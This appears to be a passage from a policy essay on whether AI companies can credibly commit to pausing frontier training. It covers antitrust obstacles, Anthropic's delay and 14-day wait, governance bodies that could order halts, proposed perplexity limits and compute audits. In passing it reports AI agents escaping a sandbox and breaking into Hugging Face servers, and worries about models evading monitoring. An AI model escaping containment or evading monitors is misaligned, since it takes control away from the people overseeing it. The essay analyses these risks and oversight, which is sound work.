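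Sacks was right that the companies could have slowed down immediately, since no law prevents a company from training less. But a company that won't slow down alone may still sincerely want everyone to slow down together. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can prefer a joint pause to a joint race and still gain by racing, unless an enforceable agreement binds both sides. A company's response to the dare therefore shows whether it will accept a loss on its own, but is weaker evidence of whether it would keep a mutual promise.

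### Why companies can't easily promise each other to pause

American antitrust law makes a mutual promise to pause much riskier than a pause by one company. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the section does not apply to a company that decides alone to stop training, because it has made no agreement.

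If two competitors agree to stop, a court may treat this as an agreement to limit output. Courts usually find such agreements illegal without considering the reasons for them. Even a court willing to weigh benefits against harms might reject safety as a defense, as the Supreme Court did when an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Felstead also considers having each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and orders pauses. This would be easier to defend, but a failed test at one company could still stop work at another, much as it would under a direct agreement between them. The companies would face years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government chose not to sue.

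Game theorists recommend conditional commitments, and a mutual pause is more likely to hold if each company states its terms, notifies the others, lets them verify that it has stopped and accepts a penalty for cheating. But each of those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement, which is a serious obstacle to making such commitments.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company can say this on its own, but the statement is vague and not binding. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. More precise terms would have made the statement more convincing, but if a rival had accepted them, the two companies would have been closer to an illegal agreement.

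Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A plaintiff might argue that the September 12 statements amounted to an agreement. Statements that set no limit or date are probably weak evidence of an agreement, so the legal risk gives companies another reason to stay vague.

Felstead suggests that regulators could issue guidance on which safety agreements they would accept. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be a more complete solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

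The antitrust problem explains why companies have not signed a mutual pause, but it is also a convenient excuse, because it does not explain why individual companies have made their own promises so loose. A company could lawfully let an outside panel decide whether it should halt, as long as the arrangement did not depend on what its rivals did.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to the passage that StanislavKrym excerpted, the company had "recently decided" that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) than it then had.

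The RSP did not clearly require this delay. Its remaining commitments to delay a model apply mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its close competitors are careful. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and said that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore set the standard, decided that it had not met it, and will decide when it has.

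Some of the sacrifices Anthropic made for the delay were fairly concrete. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety and security work. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company had used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

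Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though they had been volatile since the company's stock market debut and may have risen for other reasons. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in that debut less than two weeks earlier. Shareholders can sell their shares to someone else but can't withdraw this money during a pause, so Anthropic was unusually well placed to afford one.

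Six weeks may also overstate how much the delay slows AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research was continuing. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. It comes from a model of how AI will speed up its own development, and such models are very uncertain, but a company can stop one expensive step for weeks and lose much less than that in overall progress.

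Outsiders also had trouble telling whether Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The question was reasonable, since Anthropic had released two new models on November 9. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

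In the same essay, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei proposed that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to impose. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep pace with rivals. One would expect this gap if rivalry is the main obstacle, because a law would hold Anthropic's American competitors to the same wait. But Anthropic risks little by asking for a strict law while Congress seems unlikely to pass it.

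Lifland estimated what each wait would do if companies applied it throughout the period of rapid AI progress that he expects.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that six more generations of models would pass before Anthropic lost control of its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, or fewer if progress continued during the waits. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors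 do.

Häggström's arithmetic is, if anything, generous to Anthropic, since Lifland's estimates are shorter. His moral principle is harder to apply. It would settle the matter if stopping alone delayed the catastrophe, but Karnofsky objected that a lone pause would help less careful companies. Häggström answers only part of this objection by pointing out that Anthropic has alternatives to racing, such as abandoning the project and raising the alarm.

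Though modest, the two-week wait has an advantage over a one-time pause as a commitment. It applies after each new frontier model, possibly several times a year, and evaluators inside the company could check each time whether Anthropic had followed it. Anthropic could therefore build or lose a reputation for keeping it much sooner than with a promise to halt in an emergency. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and a good record on two-week waits would be weak evidence that it would carry out a six-month halt.

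Amodei also called for laws that would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The proposal closely resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, but it would bind all developers, not just Anthropic.

### Did the companies need to be bound?

The pauses are some evidence that companies can restrain themselves without a binding promise. OpenAI halted valuable training twice within about two months, and Anthropic delayed a major model nine months after dropping its pause promise. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz's assessment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that the company sometimes made such sacrifices and sometimes did not, seems fair.

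The theory of time inconsistency predicts that an unbound company will still stop when stopping costs less than continuing. A developer whose agents have just escaped needs to repair its security anyway, which lowers the net cost of a pause. Public alarm lowers it further. In September, legislators were demanding action and midterm elections were less than two months away, so a company that visibly carried on as usual might have invited stricter laws.

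The pauses were also short. OpenAI's training halts lasted two weeks or less, apart from the large run it left on hold, and it released Astra within about a month. Anthropic's six-week delay is longer, but still within the few months that Amodei says usually separate the leading companies. OpenAI had slowed down in the same autumn, which probably reduced what Anthropic stood to lose. Neither company has yet paused long enough to fall clearly behind a rival that kept going.

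Given this record, it is reasonable to expect a worried company to stop for a few weeks, especially after an accident. There is much less reason to expect it to halt for six months while a competitor prepares to launch, which is the situation commitment devices are meant for. Anthropic's delay could provide better evidence in January. If the company finds its security still inadequate and extends the delay while OpenAI and Google continue training, it will have shown more restraint than any of the 2026 pauses required.

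## Who can order a halt inside an AI company

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic decided when each pause of 2026 would begin and what would end it. When a decision-maker will be tempted, Rogoff's remedy is to give the decision to someone who worries more about the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have people or committees responsible for safety, but none has publicly given them final authority over whether to stop training. OpenAI comes closest, because a committee of its nonprofit parent can block a release.

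### Anthropic's two executives and its trust

Under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. The officer also interprets the policy. Anthropic does not say in the policy's governance rules who appoints the officer, who can remove them, or what happens if the two disagree. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. A co-founder has about as much to lose from a halt as the chief executive does, so outsiders have little reason to think he would weigh the danger differently, even though he may be very cautious.

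The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report when a decision rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. A second check makes sense here because any company in a close race can make that argument. However, the executives are the first to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and the reports mostly cover models that are already in use.

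The trust has some features the theory recommends. Its members hold no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, had joined. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Bernanke has run an institution of the kind Rogoff had in mind, but his record is weak evidence of how he would weigh an AI accident against a lost lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

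Anthropic's trust can't order a halt itself. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who could order the chief executive to halt work and dismiss him if he refused. In early October, however, the trust's appointees didn't hold a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats, four of them for the trust's appointees, but one of those four had been empty since May. A vote on a halt could therefore have tied, with the three remaining appointees on one side and an investors' representative, the chief executive and his sister on the other. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

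Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market debut, gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The trust keeps its majority of board seats, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The RSP's governance rules do not mention this committee.

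Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives them some legal protection if shareholders object to a halt, but does not oblige them to order one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

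### OpenAI's committee

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members to one-year terms, so the group is not independent of the person it advises. If the terms end at different points in the year, about half of the members would need reappointment during a six-month halt.

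When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California on how its Safety and Security Committee would work. The committee can require further safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the standards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds the models. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could not sit on that company's board.

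This is more than Anthropic's trust can do directly. OpenAI also promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major governance changes, so it can't take the power back quietly. Most safety frameworks lack this kind of outside enforcer, a state official with a legal interest in the promise.

But almost all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The agreements also provide for halting releases but contain much less about training. The model that escaped from its sandbox in the summer of 2026 was unreleased, so a committee that could only block releases would not have been able to prevent the incident.

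### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no outside shareholders of its own. Its Frontier Safety Framework, in the versions published in 2025, assigns reviews to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, the appropriate body must judge the safety argument adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The framework does not explicitly give the councils power to stop a training run.

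The councils consist of insiders. At the time, Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the second. Google has been wary of giving outsiders more influence. In 2019 it set up an external advisory council on AI ethics and dissolved it within about ten days, after employees objected to one of its members. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

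| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The RSP's governance rules don't say | The existing trustees | The nonprofit's board | The framework doesn't say |
| Who can dismiss them? | The governance rules don't say | Trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague | The nonprofit's board | The framework doesn't say |
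| Can they halt training as well as release? | Both, jointly with the chief executive | Neither directly | Release, but not expressly training | Release and some internal use, but not expressly training |
| Is overriding them costly or public? | No stated cost | Founders would need employees' votes | It could bring in two attorneys general | No stated cost |
| Do they hold shares? | The co-founder appointed in 2024 does | No | OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held none | Google normally pays senior staff partly in shares |

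Under the design rules, a delegate should be visibly more cautious than the managers, there should be a strong deterrent to overruling the delegate, and removing the delegate should take longer than a halt. The trust does best on financial independence, and OpenAI's committee does best on deterring overrides. Neither company has published a rule that would keep a delegate in office throughout a halt. No public record shows any of these bodies stopping something that managers badly wanted, so outsiders can judge them only by their rules and their members' careers.

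### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had nearly every formal protection a delegate can have. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, chose its own members, and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On November 17, four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details.

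Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered Altman a job the following Monday and made clear that his colleagues could join him. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The offer made the threat easy to carry out. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

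The board had the legal power to act as it did, but it lost within five days because the people it needed would not accept the decision. Posen's account of central banks would predict this outcome for an independent body with no powerful group behind it. The directors also weakened their position by not preparing staff or investors for the decision and by giving no reasons that possible defenders could have used to support it.

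The episode is a weaker test of a pause than it looks. Fortune says safety was reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal, but the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. A panel that stopped one training run and published its evidence would also ask employees to accept much less than the loss of their chief executive.

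That suggests a delegate needs a less drastic power than dismissal. The old OpenAI board could remove the chief executive, but it had no established way to order a limited halt while keeping him in his job. Anthropic's trust has a similar problem. It can request outside reviews and withhold approval from some Risk Reports, but its main power is to replace directors, and trustees who remember what happened at OpenAI in 2023 may be reluctant to use it.

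If Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees, Anthropic has also turned the kind of pressure that OpenAI's staff applied into a formal vote. That vote might support the trust, since some employees joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety, and the July petition showed that many people at AI companies want a way to slow down. But since the debut, employees also own shares they can sell, and a long halt could reduce their value.

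### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

People who cannot order a halt still matter to one, because they produce the evidence for it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news came out on October 1, and a week later the three published a letter disputing the company's reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

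*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

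Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

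Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to protect secrets that would help a rival or a thief, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to inform an outside evaluator. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how serious the breach was, or whether the company would have overlooked it in someone whose work was less awkward for it. The researchers had already lost their jobs when they made their case, while Lisa Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve as courts considered hers.

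The law gives such people only partial protection. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it, but this list does not include outside evaluators. In its RSP, Anthropic promises to protect employees who report violations of the policy and to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director. But Anthropic would investigate most complaints itself, and a promise against retaliation does not settle a dispute about whether an employee was punished for reporting a violation or for leaking information.

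The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from disagreeing openly. That would weaken oversight, because the Safety and Security Committee can't block a dangerous release if nobody tells it about the danger, and METR's reviews depend on employees answering its questions frankly. The three dismissals give a cautious employee a reason to check with a lawyer before speaking to an evaluator, though their causes are disputed and they don't prove that OpenAI punishes caution.

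### The case for letting the chief executive decide

Central bankers can read the same inflation figures as everyone else, but the evidence about an unfinished AI model is mostly inside the company, often in the heads of the people training it. A chief executive can question those people daily, whereas a committee of outsiders sees a summary that managers have prepared. The committee might halt a safe model because it misread a test, or approve a dangerous one because it didn't know what to ask.

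Managers can also act faster than a part-time committee, which could not meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's security rule allows for checking an alarm. Employees are more likely to obey their chief executive than directors they have never met, as events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggest.

An independent panel may also be hard to hold accountable. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, had agreed to give the ice cream maker an independent board to protect its social mission. After the brand decided in 2021 to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories, several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" to Unilever and that nobody could easily remove them. An AI company's panel might similarly order a needless halt that cost billions of dollars and lose nothing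 itself, whereas a chief executive would have to answer for the same mistake.

Managers ordered every known pause of 2026, which gives this case some support. But those pauses were short, and a chief executive's accountability is weaker than it sounds. Chief executives answer mainly to people who lose money during a halt, and most of the people an accident would harm have no vote. The events of 2023 also raise doubts about whether a board can dismiss a popular chief executive.

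The arguments from knowledge and speed are better, but they apply mostly to starting a halt. Lifting one is rarely as urgent, so there is usually time to show an outsider the evidence. A company could therefore let its chief executive, its safety officer or an automatic alarm stop training at once, but require an independent body to agree before training restarts. Under that rule, OpenAI's managers could still have halted training in September on their own authority, but they would have needed the Safety and Security Committee's agreement to resume on October 1.

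OpenAI could extend the committee's written authority from releases to training. Anthropic could have the trust employ the Responsible Scaling Officer on a fixed salary without shares, and require that officer's consent to restart. Either change would leave the chief executive free to be more cautious than the committee or officer. Neither would guarantee that employees backed the committee or officer in a long halt, so the company would do well to explain the rule to employees and investors before anyone had to use it.

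## Whether a pause can be measured and who would defend it

A committee that can block a restart still has to judge whether the danger has passed, and it needs allies if managers restart without its consent. Central banks have often had both a public measure to consult, the inflation rate, and allies to defend them. Posen argued that banks and other financial firms defend a strict central bank against politicians.

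### Why an inflation rate works

Official statisticians publish the inflation rate every month as a single number. A central bank that promised 2 percent and delivered 4 can make excuses but can't deny that it missed. It can't easily redefine inflation either, because it doesn't usually compile the figures. A promised exchange rate is even easier to check, since anyone can try to change money at that rate.

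A government can still falsify its statistics. Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office in 2007, and for years it reported inflation of about 10 percent while private economists estimated more than 20 percent. Few people believed the official figure, because economists could collect prices from shops themselves.

Outsiders can't do the same with an unreleased AI model. They also need to measure both how dangerous the model is and whether the company has stopped training it. The company holds most of the evidence on both.

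### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

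They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives a probability to each token that might come next. Testers show it text it has never seen and note the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

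perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually quote pretraining loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the weaker model here and 0.69 for the better one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's tests. More recent models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2.

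Perplexity can keep falling after models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, when the benchmark is no longer useful. It also reflects gains from more efficient training, which a ceiling on computing power misses. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. OpenAI published its scores even though this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, which is some evidence that it takes the idea seriously.

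However, perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model will have, and Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what will emerge in the range he is worried about. Perplexity is at best a rough guide to danger, whereas inflation is itself the harm that a central bank promises to prevent.

OpenAI has not bound itself to anything yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for an opening proposal, but accurate about what OpenAI has promised so far.

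### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that the measure misses everything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on a broad measure of ability that Anthropic uses. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), and from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

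| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz similarly points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of the company's progress in that time. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, which makes the measure more useful now than it would have been in 2024.

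Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models did (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). A cap might therefore cut the speed of progress by half at most, and by less if companies shifted effort to other methods. Ivanov questions how well this applies to the leading companies' private models.

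Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Scores are hard to compare even when no one games them, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a second company split each of the three tokens in the earlier example in two, and its model still gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

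That gives Anthropic a reason to dislike the measure, but people outside the company have raised the same objections. Scoring models per character of text would fix the problem with tokens. It would not prevent deliberate adjustments, so an outside examiner would probably have to run the test on text that no company had seen.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI development more dangerous. The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning would resemble the seesaw effect that Acemoglu and colleagues found after central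 bank reforms.

Kaplan would also track finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Anthropic has already redefined its threshold for automated research twice this year because it proved hard to apply. Having several measures could also let a company under pressure emphasize whichever one favored continuing.

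None of these scores can show whether a company has stopped. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their computing power and publish audited totals. In their example, a company spends 66 percent of its computing power on making models more capable if it isn't slowing down, and 20 percent if it is. They concede that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they are right, an auditor could easily detect a fall from 66 to 20 percent, and so could tell whether a company that announced a halt had carried it out.

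### What starts a pause, what ends it and who judges

In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how AI is speeding up its own development, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global slowdown or pause. The company acknowledged that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, objected that Anthropic then answered none of these questions. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, he called a pause without exit conditions "merely a deferral". He asked how well researchers would have to understand a model's inner workings before training could resume, and who would verify that they did.

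Later proposals have answered some of this. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei outlined a law in his November essay that would let the government or licensed outside testers block both training and release.

| | What starts it | What ends it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call in June | No danger threshold, but other leading developers must verifiably slow down too | Not stated | Not stated |
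| OpenAI's proposed limits | An agreed score, not yet chosen | A milestone in monitoring AI | Not stated |
| Anthropic's delay in November | Anthropic finds its security and alignment inadequate | Anthropic is satisfied, in January at the earliest | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | A model reaches a threshold without matching safety gains | The safety gains arrive | The government or licensed testers |

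Pachocki's example of a milestone is the most concrete exit condition so far. Developers now watch for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and he expects methods like this to become less reliable as models improve. He suggests that companies stop at the limit until they have a replacement for this kind of monitoring. Somebody would still have to decide whether the new method was good enough. A company that had been waiting for months would want to say yes, just as Anthropic's staff had felt pressure to find that models were below its thresholds.

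Amodei's proposal is the only one of the four that gives the decision to an outsider, and it depends on Congress. A company could adopt much of it now by signing a contract that names its testers and bars the company from resuming without their consent.

### Employees

The company's own researchers would be the first to notice a breach. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Its website lists 1,171 signatories.

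The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later. They did not ask their employers to pause, or promise to resign or stop work if an employer broke its word. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki all signed, so this was not a staff rebellion against managers. The statement is good evidence that many people in the industry want a slowdown to be possible, but it gives little reason to think they would enforce one.

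Employees can exert pressure. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, but they were defending their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise in February 2026 provoked no employee response on that scale.

Researchers may have more influence when choosing a job. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in this account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. However, a company can attract recruits by making a good promise long before it has to keep it.

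A researcher has more to lose once she is hired. If she holds $2 million in shares and a long halt would cut their price by a fifth, enforcing the promise would cost her $400,000. Resigning alone would probably change nothing. A conditional commitment could help here too. Researchers could pledge in advance to stop work on a model after a clear breach, but only if, say, a third of their colleagues had signed the same pledge.

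### Investors and customers

Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before Amodei announced the six-week delay. On November 30, the day of the announcement, they were up about 8 percent in early trading, at $98.85, according to Parekh. They closed even higher, so investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

The rise can't show much more than that, because Amodei published proposals for legislation and several other safety measures at the same time. Investors may also have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or taken his warnings as a sign of how powerful Anthropic's next models would be. Investors can defend a pause promise only if a company's share price falls when it breaks one. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it withdrew its promise in February. By June its investors valued it at almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026),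 so the withdrawal can't have worried them much.

Some investors would lose less from a pause than others. Suppose a pause costs Anthropic $10 billion in sales, and $7 billion of that goes to Google and Microsoft. A fund with equal stakes in all three companies bears its share of a $3 billion loss, while someone who owns only Anthropic bears a share of the full $10 billion. The fund also owns banks, airlines and hospitals that a serious AI accident could damage. But Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes on general matters, so even a group of such funds could not force the company to keep its promise.

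Customers have even less reason to help. Most want a better model soon, and a pause would delay it. Amodei says responsible practices sometimes attract customers as well as recruits, but there is little evidence of customers leaving a company because it weakened a safety promise. Banks and hospitals that fear cyberattacks are a possible exception. They are well organized and used to dealing with regulators, so they might defend a pause the way financial firms oppose inflation in Posen's account. But they also increasingly rely on AI, and could stop supporting a pause, just as Brazilian banks stopped opposing inflation once they had learned to profit from it.

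### Legislators

Legislators have the most power to punish a breach, and most of them have less money at stake in a company's growth than its staff or investors do. But many worry that a slowdown would help China. Even under California's SB 53, a company can avoid the small fine for breaking its promise by rewriting the promise first.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington as the balance of power there was about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. This would make a promise easier to defend, because a company would have to persuade many legislatures, instead of one, to ignore a breach. But legislators can only punish a breach they can recognize, and they would struggle to decide whether a company was right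 to call a secret model safe.

Measurement is therefore the more urgent task, and companies are closer to solving it. Within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both published scores that AI companies rarely share. They still lack an agreed limit, a reliable test of finished models, and an examiner they did not choose. Finding people to defend a pause will be harder, because those with the most power over a company mostly gain when it keeps training, and nobody has yet substantially penalized an AI company for abandoning a pause promise.
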